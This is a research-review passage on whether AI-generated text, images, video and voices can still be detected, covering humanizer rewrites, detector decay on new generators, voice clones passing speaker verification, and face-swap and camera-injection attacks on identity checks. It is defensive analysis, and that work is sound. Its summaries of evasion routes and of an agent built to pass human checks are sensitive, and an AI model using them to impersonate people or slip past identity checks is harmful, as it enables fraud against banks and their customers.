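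Xu and colleagues ran a short news item about British police through their rewriting method, which uses a base model, ten times. Both detectors then rated the result 100% human. But the rewrite had changed the date of a criticism of London's police from 2016 to November 2018 and added that officers were "caught on camera". An AI judge still gave it 9 out of 10 for preserving the meaning. Errors like these could embarrass a journalist or a student, but they wouldn't matter to someone writing fake product reviews.

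Detectors can also use features that rewording doesn't change. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) compared 2,250 company blog posts from before ChatGPT with 11,250 AI posts written from the same briefs. A language model scored each post on 176 structural features, such as what evidence it gives and how it orders its points. A classifier using only these features scored 97.0 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed AI posts and false flags. The score was still 96.1 after each AI model had reworded its own posts. This is encouraging for defenders, but the rewording wasn't meant to change the structure. Someone might defeat this method too by giving the model their own detailed outline, although they would then be doing part of the writing themselves.

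### When people and models write together

In their main experiment, Karr and colleagues had an AI model improve the prose of 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After revision, Pangram flagged 64% of these abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

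These flags are correct about the wording, since a model chose many of the words, but they mislead a reader who takes them to mean that the researcher didn't do the work. The detectors also flagged most abstracts that the model had written from scratch, so a flag doesn't show whether the model edited an abstract or wrote all of it. Karr and colleagues point out that an author who openly accepts a model's edits can run a greater risk than one who has a model write everything and then uses a humanizer. However, their instructions asked for real rewriting, so grammar corrections alone might trigger fewer flags.

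Light AI editing can be enough to make some detectors flag human-written text as AI-generated. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the commercial detector Originality.ai wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles. It flagged 88% of such articles when the models Mistral and Gemma 3 had slightly polished them.

Some detectors have a third label, "mixed", but it is less reliable. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Pangram's false positive rate on essays from before ChatGPT was much higher when "mixed" counted as AI use. There is also no agreement on what the label should cover. In one collection used by Desai and colleagues, the most lightly edited texts differ from the human originals in a median of 2% of their words, and the researchers count them as AI prose. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label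 only above a certain amount of editing. The researchers left it out of this part of the comparison because its apparent errors would have been differences of definition.

A text's prose and its ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, can each come from a person or a model. In one collection, people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to AI in 98% of the sampled cases, and Gemini 4 Argon did so in 30%. So a model's ideas can be recognizable even when none of its sentences remain. These results don't settle how much help is acceptable, and a teacher who wants to know what a student contributed will learn more from drafts, revision histories and a conversation.

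### Estimating the share of AI text in a collection

An editor or researcher may only need to know how common AI writing is, not who wrote each text. This is a much easier problem, because they can subtract a detector's errors from the total without knowing which flags are wrong.

Suppose that 20% of 10,000 essays are AI-written, and that a poor detector catches 30% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the human ones. It flags 600 AI essays and 800 human ones, so most of its accusations are false. But someone who knows both error rates can work backward:

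AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here this gives (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.20, the right answer. With 10,000 essays, chance alone would usually move the estimate by no more than about 3 percentage points.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran Pangram on each newspaper article it studied. Madler gives the resulting estimate of AI use as about 9% of new US newspaper articles. As a check, the study also ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI and 500 that it had labeled human. GPTZero gave the same label to 392 of the first group and 490 of the second.

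If those rates held for all the articles, excluding any labeled "mixed", GPTZero would flag 78% of the 9% that Pangram flags and 2% of the other 91%. The total would be 8.9% of all articles, close to Pangram's 9%, but Pangram would label about a fifth of the articles GPTZero flagged as human. The detectors' labels can therefore differ for many individual journalists and still support the same conclusion about the industry. Agreement on the total doesn't prove it is correct, since both detectors could miss the same AI articles.

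Madler also cites estimates of up to 24% for corporate press releases and, from an industry analysis, about half for new English web articles. These estimates aren't directly comparable because the studies use different methods and count different degrees of AI involvement.

Estimates for whole collections are sensitive to the assumed error rates. If the poor detector's false positive rate were 12% rather than the assumed 10%, it would flag 1,560 essays, and the same formula would put the AI share at 28% instead of 20%. Measuring this rate on texts from before ChatGPT works only if human writing in the genre hasn't changed much since. Errors in the true positive rate also distort the estimate. If the false positive rate is 10% but half of the AI-written essays have gone through a humanizer whose output the detector never catches, the detector flags 1,100 essays. Researchers who don't know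 about the humanizer would then put the AI share at 5% instead of 20%.

The method also becomes less reliable as models get closer to human writing, though more slowly than judgments about single texts do. If the difference between the true and false positive rates fell from 20 percentage points to 2, an equally precise estimate would require roughly 100 times as many essays, or about a million. The researchers would also have to know the false positive rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

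## Are image and video detectors losing to newer generators?

Detectors that nobody updates perform badly on newer generators. Detectors built on strong general vision models, or retrained on recent fakes, still recognize most images from generators released since December 2024. Fake video is harder to detect. Detectors catch far fewer real-world fake images and videos when the verifier can tolerate few false accusations.

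### What gives a fake image away

Many generators produce a small, compressed version of an image and then enlarge it, which can leave faint patterns that repeat at regular intervals. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into waves of different frequencies, shows these patterns as spikes. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) explains that GANs, an older type of generator, often left such patterns. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, can leave similar but subtler ones.

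Another detection method uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and then regenerate it. An image that the model could have made comes back almost unchanged, while a photograph tends to lose detail. The method is slow because it takes many steps.

Detectors and people can also look for errors in the scene, such as shadows that point in different directions, reflections that don't match the light, or deformed hands.

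The pixel patterns change with every generator release because they depend on the generator's weights and how it samples, as Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*. Ordinary sharing also weakens the patterns. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where most of them are, and shrinking an image blends neighboring pixels, but neither removes a shadow that falls the wrong way.

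*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports how well detectors identified face-swapped photographs. Shrinking the photographs to 128 pixels lowered the AUROC of SBI, an older detector, from 0.86 to 0.36. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a detector whose AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.80 on the same test.

Developers can prepare detectors for this damage. In *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors*, Pellegrini, Pandolfini and colleagues (2025) trained four models on images compressed up to three times in a row, as happens when people download and repost a picture. This, together with milder versions of other distortions, raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar generators from 0.90 to 0.93.

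### Detectors left unchanged

The best evidence that detectors are losing accuracy comes from images people posted on X. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) used Community Notes, the corrections that X users attach to misleading posts, to collect 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and an equal number of genuine images with misleading captions. It tested six detectors on all of them without retraining. These included RINE and B-Free, which are specialized image detectors, and Gemma 3 and Grok, which are general AI models that had to answer "AI" or "real".

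| Detector | True positive rate, early 2023 | True positive rate, late 2025 | False positive rate, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

False positive rates stayed roughly stable, so the detectors got worse mainly because they missed more of the newer fakes. But those rates were high from the start. If RINE wrongly flagged about 30% of genuine images throughout, a flag multiplied the odds that an image was AI-generated by about 2.4 in early 2023 but by only 1.3 in late 2025, when it provided almost no evidence.

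These results don't show that newer images are undetectable. Nobody retrained the detectors, so we can't tell from the study whether they were out of date or whether newer images contain less evidence of being fake. A fixed threshold can also exaggerate the decline. At its standard threshold, BitMind's detector caught only 41% of images altered with LaMa, a program that fills in part of a picture. But its scores separated these images from genuine ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98), so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

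The labels are imperfect too. Chrysidis and colleagues assigned them using keywords in the notes and Gemma 3's judgment of the notes. In a sample they checked by hand, they agreed with 91% of the "AI-generated" labels for images. Gemma 3 was also one of the detectors, so its results may be inflated. Some notes cite a chatbot's opinion as evidence, and the chatbot mentioned most is Grok, which missed more than half of the AI images from late 2025. The dataset also leaves out fakes that no user noticed, which may be harder to detect.

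About 60% of the misleading images in the wider collection were genuine images with false captions, and only 16% were AI-generated, so even a perfect detector would not have helped with most of them.

An earlier test had already shown how poorly laboratory results carry over to social media. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images and 45 hours of video that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Three open-source image detectors had an average AUROC of 0.97 on their original test data and 0.54 on this collection. For three video detectors, the average fell from 0.93 to 0.55. (The paper reports a 50% fall for video, but the scores it lists imply about 41%.)

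That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of newer generators, because it compares tidy academic collections with cases that people found hard to judge. The best commercial products still had AUROCs of 0.90 on images and 0.79 on video. When the researchers retrained the open-source detectors on 60% of those cases, the best video detector's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.82 on the rest. Two of the three image detectors barely improved, probably because there were too few images to learn from.

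### Performance on the next generator

A detector would be much more useful if it could recognize fakes from generators that didn't exist when its developers trained it. Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, found almost no such ability. They trained small models on six collections of fakes in the order of their release, from 2018 to 2024, and tested them along the way on collections still to come. Across 618 training setups, the AUROC on the next collection never exceeded 0.594, which is 0.094 better than guessing. With each further collection, this margin shrank on average to 54% of its previous size. The researchers combined the two numbers into a formula for compounding decay:

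AUROC = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54^k

k is the number of steps beyond the next collection. The formula gives 0.594 for k = 0, 0.551 for k = 1, 0.527 for k = 2 and 0.515 for k = 3, which is barely better than guessing.

These detectors had little ability to lose, since even the best was close to guessing at the first step. The steps are dataset releases at irregular intervals, so the formula can't be used to predict how many months a detector will last. The formula also combines the best first result with an average rate of shrinkage, which is hard to estimate when the margins are so close to zero.

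Fontana and colleagues conclude that each generator leaves a unique signature, so learning to detect one doesn't help with the next. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the last two collections both contain images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet models trained on one and tested on the other had AUROCs no higher than 0.594. The collections differ in many other ways. For example, some contain face-swapped videos, while others contain entirely synthetic pictures. The same small models had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.96 when trained on all six collections together, so they could learn to recognize these fakes once they had examples.

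Pellegrini and colleagues got far better results from a similar experiment. They arranged 36 image generators from 2017 to 2024 in order of release and divided them into groups of four. At each step they trained a detector on every generator so far and tested it on the next group, with compression like that on social media. With standard training, the average AUROC on the next group was between 0.85 and 0.95, depending on the detector model. The best setup, which used more altered copies of each training image, reached 0.97. Pellegrini and colleagues used more generators and larger models pretrained on huge image collections, which probably explains part of the difference from Fontana and colleagues' results.

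The strongest evidence on the newest generators comes from FOX, a detector that Giakoumoglou and colleagues developed. They started with DINOv3, a general vision model, and adapted it only briefly, because longer training tends to make a detector memorize the generators it has seen. More than 98% of the fakes they trained it on came from a single Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. FOX nevertheless had a mean AUROC of 0.934 on 14 generators that it had not trained on, all released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.

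FOX did much worse than its average on one of the 14 generators, FLUX.2 Klein, where its AUROC of 0.536 was barely better than chance. An attacker who can choose freely among generators needs only one that FOX detects this poorly.

The attacker doesn't need much skill. Thakur and colleagues trained five detectors on art from older diffusion models and tested them on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The detectors classified many of the new pictures as human-made, although nobody had tried to disguise them.

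Giakoumoglou and colleagues also retrained RINE, the detector that did so badly on the images from X. On a partly older set of 14 generators, retraining raised its mean AUROC from 0.638 to 0.879, even though the new training data included no images from those 14. Much of RINE's weakness on newer images was therefore adaptation lag. RINE improved more on Google's Nano Banana Pro (from 0.335 to 0.938) than on GPT-Image-2 (from 0.294 to 0.748), perhaps because most of the new training images came from another Google model. B-Free, which had started at 0.933, got slightly worse with the same retraining.

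These studies reach such different conclusions partly because they measured different things.

| Test | What the detectors had learned from | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysidis and colleagues | Their original training data | Images posted on X, 2023–2025 | RINE's true positive rate fell from 75% to 39% |
| Chandra and colleagues | Older academic collections | Suspicious media from 2024 | Average AUROC of 0.54 for images and 0.55 for video |
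| Fontana and colleagues | All earlier collections, using small models | The next collection, often of another kind | AUROC of 0.594 at best |
| Pellegrini and colleagues | All earlier generators, mostly using larger models | The next four generators | Average AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the setup |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Mostly one Google model | 14 generators released after December 2024 | Mean AUROC of 0.934, but 0.536 on one generator |

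The more optimistic results come from benchmarks in which nobody chose the generator or edited the picture to get past the detector. These results show that new generators still leave recognizable traces, but they probably overstate how well the detectors would do against a determined forger.

### Generated video

BitMind tries to keep its detectors current by paying outside contributors in a continuous competition. Some submit detectors, while others submit AI-generated media and earn more when it fools the current detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested three successive versions of the detectors on a fixed set of recent fakes and matching genuine media. The fake videos included clips from Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.6 and Wan 2.6.

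| Version | AUROC, images | AUROC, video |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The company had trained the later versions on other output from these generators, so the improvement shows how well it caught up with them. Even without that training, the November version did far better than guessing.

In a second test, the April version was run on material that contributors made more than two months after its release. It detected 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no genuine media, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate, and it covered less than three weeks, which is too short to show a decline in detection rates.

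The same version did much worse on the videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*. Its AUROC was 0.822, and with a threshold that allowed 1% false positives, it caught only 24% of the fakes, compared with 58% for images. If 1% of 10,000 uploaded videos were fake, the video detector would catch 24 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 99 genuine videos, so only about a fifth of its flags would be correct.

These videos circulated in 2024, before the Sora 2 clips that the detector handled well, so the generator's age is only part of the problem. Chandra and colleagues looked at which videos the open-source detectors got wrong. Before retraining, accuracy was 21% lower on videos that seemed to come entirely from a diffusion model. Retraining cut this gap to 5%, which is consistent with adaptation lag. Retraining helped less with videos that mixed real and altered faces, where the gap fell from 31% to 17%. For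 changes outside the face, such as an altered object or location, the gap grew from 17% to 35% after retraining. Most video detectors are built to examine faces and to detect videos that are fake throughout, so a forger who changes only a small part of a genuine video has an advantage that newer training examples don't necessarily remove.

### Image size and variety

Researchers can study detection without adaptation lag by training each detector on the generator it will be tested on. Aczel and colleagues at ETH Zürich did this for 19 collections of images, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs of food. They trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, then trained six kinds of detector to tell its output from the originals. They measured each collection's complexity by how poorly its images compress.

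Detection was easiest on image collections of intermediate complexity. Average accuracy across the six detectors was 76% to 82% on the four simplest collections and 95% to 99% on five of intermediate complexity, such as house numbers and satellite pictures. On the most complex collections, it was mostly between 80% and 91%. The researchers attribute this pattern to two causes: a generator can copy simple images almost perfectly, and the variety in complex collections makes its mistakes harder to detect.

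The second half of this explanation depends on the detector. The strongest one, a network already trained on a large collection of photographs, was 99.9% accurate on the food pictures, while the smallest was only 58% accurate. So the generator's mistakes were still there, but the weaker detectors couldn't find them. On the four simplest collections, even the strongest detector was only 94% to 99% accurate.

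Detectors did better on larger images. For one collection of medical scans, the researchers compared widths of 32, 64 and 128 pixels, and every detector was highly accurate at 128. The generator reproduced fine detail poorly at that size, so the detectors had more flaws to find.

All these images are tiny. The main experiments used images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 in total, while those in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* average about a million pixels. The experiments also used one modest type of generator, so we can infer little from them about how well commercial systems reproduce fine detail in large pictures. They do suggest that a verifier should ask for the original file, since a thumbnail may have lost most of the evidence.

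Aczel and colleagues expect detectors to lose eventually, because no detector can tell generated images from real ones if the two have identical distributions. Their own generators hadn't come close to that point, even on images of 1,024 pixels.

### Human viewers

People are not much better than chance at identifying AI-generated images. Aczel and colleagues cite experiments in which participants were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People and programs also make different mistakes. According to Thakur and colleagues, people rely more on lighting, anatomy and whether a scene makes sense, so tiny pixel changes that can fool a program don't affect them much. Expert artists recognize AI art better than other people do, but they also tend to mistake unusual or abstract human work for AI.

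Trained analysts with time to investigate seem to do much better. The leader of the *Deepfake-Eval-2024* team reviewed a sample of colleagues' labels and disagreed with 9% of those for images and 6.6% of those for videos. For images, every disagreement was about whether to label the item "unknown", and none was between "real" and "fake". Two analysts can still make the same mistake, and the team left items labeled "unknown" out of the final collection. Besides looking at the items, the analysts ran reverse image searches, found the original recordings and read fact-checkers' reports, and these methods don't get harder as generators produce more realistic images and videos.

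## Is a voice or a live face still evidence of who someone is?

A familiar voice is now weak evidence of identity if anyone has a reason to clone it. Software that compares voices accepts many clones, and listeners usually mistake a clone for the real person. Programs that look for signs of synthesis can catch nearly all fakes like those in their training data, but many do badly on newer ones. Live video has similar weaknesses, although the phone filming it can supply other evidence.

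A bank clerk who hears what sounds like a customer's voice has to decide both whether the speech is synthetic and whether it comes from the customer. Some people with motor neurone disease speak with a synthetic voice based on recordings of their own, and researchers probably coined the term "voice cloning" for this work, according to King (2026) in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*. A detector would be right to call their speech synthetic, even though they are who they claim to be. It would also be right to call a talented mimic's speech human, even though the mimic is not the customer.

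### How software compares voices

Speaker verification is an automatic check of whether a voice belongs to the person the speaker claims to be. It usually works like this:

1. The customer enrolls by recording some speech. A neural network turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarizes how the voice sounds. ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used network, produces 192 numbers.
2. When someone later calls and claims to be that customer, the network turns the new speech into an embedding too.
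3. The software measures how closely the two lists agree, often by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.
4. The bank accepts the caller if the similarity is above a threshold.

The network learns from recordings labeled by speaker, and training moves recordings of the same person closer together. This works well for human voices. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an equal error rate of 0.87% for ECAPA-TDNN on a standard test. But one person's embedding varies with the microphone, the phone line, the speaker's age and whether they are shouting. The threshold has to allow for this, so a clone only has to fall within the range that the bank already tolerates from its customer.

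Developers of cloning software try to increase the same similarity that the bank checks. King explains that researchers commonly judge a clone by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the real speaker's. Some also generate several versions and use speaker verification to discard those that don't resemble the target enough.

In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often cloned voices pass speaker verification. They set an ECAPA-TDNN verifier to accept only 1 in 10,000 human impostors, then tested it with clones of 50 Mandarin speakers. The verifier accepted 43% of the clones from one open-source program, 56% from another and 83% from a third.

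Suppose the verifier accepts genuine customers 95% of the time. The customer is then 9,500 times as likely to produce a match as a random human impostor, so a match is excellent evidence against ordinary impersonation. But the customer is only about 1.7 times as likely to match as a clone made with the second program, and 1.1 times as likely as one made with the third. If cloning is a realistic possibility, a match gives the bank almost no evidence that it is dealing with the customer.

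The paper's summary refers to commercial verification systems, but the verifier described in the paper is a research model, and a bank's product might do better or worse. The cloning programs also had 20 minutes of each speaker's voice to learn from. That much audio is easy to find for a politician or a podcaster, but the results don't show what a fraudster could do with a short voicemail greeting.

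### What listeners hear

Two large studies asked people whether a pair of recordings came from the same speaker. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) found that listeners usually thought a clone and its source were the same person. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found that listeners said they were different people in 41% of answers. These results look less contradictory when compared with the answers for real recordings.

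| Pair of recordings | "Same person", Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | "Same person", Tang and Groh (all answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one speaker | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of the same speaker | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two speakers | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's listeners also judged two real recordings of one person to be of different people 31% of the time, so cloning added only 10 percentage points to the error. Their task was harder than the one in Barrington and colleagues' study. They heard public figures in different interviews and podcasts, where the microphone, the room and the speaker's mood can all change. When the speakers differed, they shared a broad accent group, gender and age bracket. Barrington and colleagues used recordings that volunteers had made through a single web application, mostly by reading one sentence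 aloud. The studies also used different commercial cloning systems, which may explain some of the gap between their results.

The 41% is a share of individual answers. Most listeners heard a different person in only 26% of the 400 clone pairs, and listeners were evenly split on another 16%. A fraudster can generate many clips and use the best, so results for the average clone probably understate the danger. But about 78% of the answers came from people who hadn't identified the first speaker. Tang and Groh cite earlier research in which people matched familiar voices more accurately, so a close colleague might do better than these listeners.

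Recognizing an artificial voice was harder. Barrington and colleagues played single clips to a separate group of 300 people, who correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Because they called the other 33% of real voices fake, a "fake" judgment raised the odds that a voice was a clone by a factor of only about 1.9. If 1 in 100 callers were using a clone, a caller judged fake would still be genuine about 98% of the time.

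However, listeners may notice something that speaker verification misses. Tang and Groh compared listeners' answers with the similarity scores of eleven speech models. At high similarity scores, people were less likely to answer "same" for synthetic voices than expected from the pattern for real recordings. None of the models was trained on listeners' judgments. A model that was might flag some of the clones that verification now accepts, but it would also learn people's mistakes about real voices.

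### Programs that detect synthetic speech

Many speaker verification systems add a detector for synthetic speech. These detectors don't need to identify the speaker, and most check the sound wave for small flaws that people may not notice.

Hong and colleagues trained such a detector on the same three cloning programs. Its equal error rate was 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those programs, but 24.84% on speech from eight other systems. At the higher rate, the bank would wrongly flag about a quarter of its real customers and miss about a quarter of the clones.

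The second test had only 326 clips, so chance could move the result by about 7 percentage points either way. The same detector had error rates of 3.5% and 4.6% on two English collections from 2021, which also contain speech from systems it had not trained on. Unfamiliar systems alone therefore don't explain the sharp drop in accuracy. The eight systems were newer, and Hong and colleagues found that the detector often failed on those with natural rhythm and breathing.

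*VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors, without retraining, on English and Spanish speech from ten systems, most of them released or updated in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and five were close to guessing or worse. On Seed-VC, a program that converts one person's speech into another's voice, no detector had an equal error rate below 41%. *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) paired eight detectors with 17 generators and found no detector reliable against all of them.

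The detector in *Teffic-Audio* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did far better. Its equal error rate was 1.454% on 14 test collections combined, using a single threshold for all 14, which is more demanding than choosing the best threshold for each. On the hardest collection, the error rate was 7.0%.

Most of these collections date from 2019 to 2024, and the training data included the official training portions of some of them. Sharma and Wang didn't test Teffic-Audio, so its low error rate doesn't show how it would do on their newer speech. But the low rate suggests that poor training causes many of the failures. The public version of AASIST, a small older detector design, had an error rate of 32.8% on the 14 collections. When Lin and colleagues trained the same design on their own data, with many kinds of added distortion, the rate fell to 15.7%.

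A detector that catches every fake can still be hard to use if it also flags many real recordings. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a detector entered in a contest where other teams earned points for fakes that evaded detection. It caught all of the other teams' fakes but wrongly flagged 11.25% of the real recordings in one part of the test. At that rate, a call center with 10,000 genuine calls and 10 cloned ones would get 1,125 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct. With Teffic-Audio's error rate, there would be about 145 false alarms, and 6% of the flags would be correct. A flag from either detector might justify an extra security question, but not refusing to serve the caller.

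### What retraining recovers

In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test whether a detector failed on new synthetic speech because it had not yet adapted to it.

Researchers further trained part of F5-TTS, an open speech generator, to make its output more like real speech, without using any of the test detectors in the training. On recordings of people reading audiobooks, the equal error rate of one fixed detector rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, while measures of speech quality barely changed. About half of the rise came from a change in loudness, but the rest remained when the researchers matched the volume.

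Retraining the detector on the updated generator's speech from 20 speakers lowered its error rate to 1.7% in a test on 40 other speakers. Retraining it on a different collection of recordings instead still lowered the error rate on the audiobook test to 7.5%. Both kinds of retraining also made the detector better at recognizing the original generator, although neither included speech from that version.

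The lowest error rate any detector could achieve on this test is therefore at most 1.7%, which means the total variation distance between genuine and synthetic speech was at least 0.97. At least 17.7 of the fixed detector's 19.4 percentage points of error were avoidable. The update had made the synthetic speech look different to the detector, but not much closer to real speech.

However, retraining on the audiobook recordings also raised the detector's error rate on one older test collection from 2.9% to 8.4%. Retraining on the other set of new examples raised it only to 3.4%, so the choice of examples matters. The experiment covered only one generator, one detector and clean recordings, so it doesn't show that retraining would recover as much accuracy on phone calls or against every new generator.

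### Why phone calls leave less evidence

A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, while the recordings that researchers use often extend to 8,000. The line removes much of the hiss of an "s", along with any traces of synthesis above 3,400 hertz. If genuine and cloned speech pass through the same channel, the total variation distance between them, which limits how well any detector can tell them apart, can't grow. Retraining can't restore what the line removed, though it may help a detector use the remaining evidence.

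Phone lines and compression degrade some acoustic signs of a fake voice more than others. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (2026) compares several kinds of acoustic measurement under seven phone and compression conditions. The full set became unstable on narrow phone channels. Four measurements of the first formant, a low resonance of the mouth and throat, gave nearly the same error rate under all seven conditions, probably because phone lines carry most of that frequency range. These four aren't accurate enough to detect fakes by themselves, but an expert could use them to explain to a court why a recording seems fake.

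Some newer call software uses neural codecs, which compress speech into a short code and rebuild it with a neural network. Many speech generators produce their output with the same kind of network, so a genuine call can carry traces that a detector has learned to associate with fakes, as *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found in tests that neural codecs hurt detection more than conventional compression did. The most fragile detectors were those trained to treat real speech as fake once it had passed through such a codec. Phone companies could reduce the damage by using codecs that preserve more of the evidence. The first study adapted a codec to do this, which substantially lowered detection errors at low data rates.

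Developers can also train detectors to handle noise and bad connections. Background noise raised the error rate of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.8% to 16.2%, but training with distorted examples brought it down to 2.6%. For Teffic-Audio, Lin and colleagues simulated phone codecs, lost data packets, echo and noise during training, which cut the combined error rate from 5.4% to 1.5%.

In Sharma and Wang's tests, by contrast, adding noise sometimes made fakes easier to detect. Their best detector's error rate fell from 26.7% to 17.4% with moderately strong noise, while MP3 compression raised it to 48.4%. They altered only the synthetic recordings, so the detector may have been using the noise to identify fakes, whereas on a real phone line customers' voices are noisy too.

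A poor line also weakens the comparison with the stored voice. Genuine customers get lower similarity scores when they enroll on one device and call on another. A bank that doesn't want to turn them away has to accept lower scores, which makes it easier for cloned voices to pass.

### What banks and forensic experts should accept

Hong and colleagues conclude that a voice alone is unlikely to protect an account reliably and recommend combining it with other factors. Two of the six researchers work for WeBank, a Chinese online bank, but the recommendation is not banking industry policy. It does follow from their results. Suppose a clone has a 56% chance of passing the voice comparison and a 25% chance of passing the detector. If the two checks fail independently, 14% of attempts would succeed, and a fraudster with three tries would get in more than a third of the time. Also requiring a code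 from a registered device would stop all of these attempts unless the fraudster could obtain the code too.

Forensic experts were cautious about voice evidence long before AI clones existed. According to a 2024 guide from a US forensic standards body, cited by Yang and colleagues, the wider field has rejected "voiceprinting", or matching voices by comparing pictures of their sound. Under European guidelines, examiners instead assess how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect spoke than if someone else did. Yang and colleagues argue that examiners must now consider a third explanation, that a machine reproduced the suspect's voice. A close match can be strong evidence that the speaker wasn't another person, but it does almost nothing to rule out a clone.

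### Live video and remote identity checks

Video calls can be faked too. Yang and colleagues describe how an employee in Hong Kong transferred about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million) after a video conference with a fake chief financial officer. King notes that software should detect fakes with both sound and picture more easily than audio-only fakes, because the sound and picture may not match. But the employee had to judge the call while it was happening, and an ordinary video meeting gives participants little evidence beyond what they see and hear.

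Companies that enroll customers online have more control. They use remote identity proofing to check that a new customer is a particular real person. The customer typically photographs an identity document and films their own face. Software compares the two faces, much as speaker verification compares voices. Because a photograph of the right person could pass this comparison, many companies add a liveness check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera.

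In one kind of liveness check, the company asks the customer to do something unpredictable, such as turn left or read out random digits. This defeats a recording, because the fraudster can't know the request in advance. It is much weaker against a program that swaps faces in real time. When the fraudster turns left, the victim's face turns left too, so the company has to fall back on passive detection and look for errors in the picture, such as a blurred edge when a hand passes in front of the face.

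Liveness cues in sound have the same weakness. King describes a 2015 detector that checked for the small pops that breath makes when it hits a microphone. A recording played through a loudspeaker may lack these pops, but an attacker who knows about the check can add them.

Fraudsters can also bypass the camera. In an injection attack, software feeds the app a fake video in place of the camera's signal. When a fraudster holds a photograph, a mask or a screen up to the camera, the picture may show glare, flat lighting or the screen's pixels. These clues don't appear in an injection attack because nothing is held up to the lens. A liveness check that is excellent at recognizing masks and screens may therefore miss an injected video, so a company needs to test it against both kinds of attack.

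Device checks are meant to block injection. An app can ask the phone's security hardware for a signed statement that the app is unaltered and is running on a recognized phone with an unmodified operating system. This makes it harder to replace the camera's signal, but the company still needs the liveness check because a fraudster may find a flaw in the phone's software or point a genuine camera at a very good screen. Customers who use a web browser on a computer are harder to protect, because a website usually can't tell as much about the camera and the software that controls it.

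Banks can rely much more on the device when verifying returning customers. When a customer enrolls, the phone can create a secret key and keep it in its security hardware. Later, the customer's face unlocks the key, the phone signs with it, and the bank checks only the signature. A perfect copy of the customer's face is of little use to someone who doesn't have the phone. But this protection starts only after the bank has correctly identified the customer once. The bank has to identify the customer again whenever someone reports a lost phone and asks to register a new one, so a fraudster with a convincing face swap has a good reason to claim that the phone is lost.

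## Can a website still tell a person from an AI agent?

A website can still recognize most AI agents that do nothing to hide, mainly from traces of the software that controls the browser. Puzzles have become weak evidence that a visitor is human, and one agent built to look like a person got past nearly nine in ten checks on live sites. Digital credentials are stronger evidence, because an agent can't forge one by acting more like a person. But a credential shows only that a person once obtained it, so the current visitor could still be an agent.

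### Puzzles that only people can solve

A CAPTCHA is a test that nearly every person can pass and no current program can. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues tied each test to an unsolved problem in AI, so that a program that passes the test could be used to solve the problem. They reasoned that either the test would let websites tell people from programs, or a program would pass it and AI researchers would gain the solution to a hard problem.

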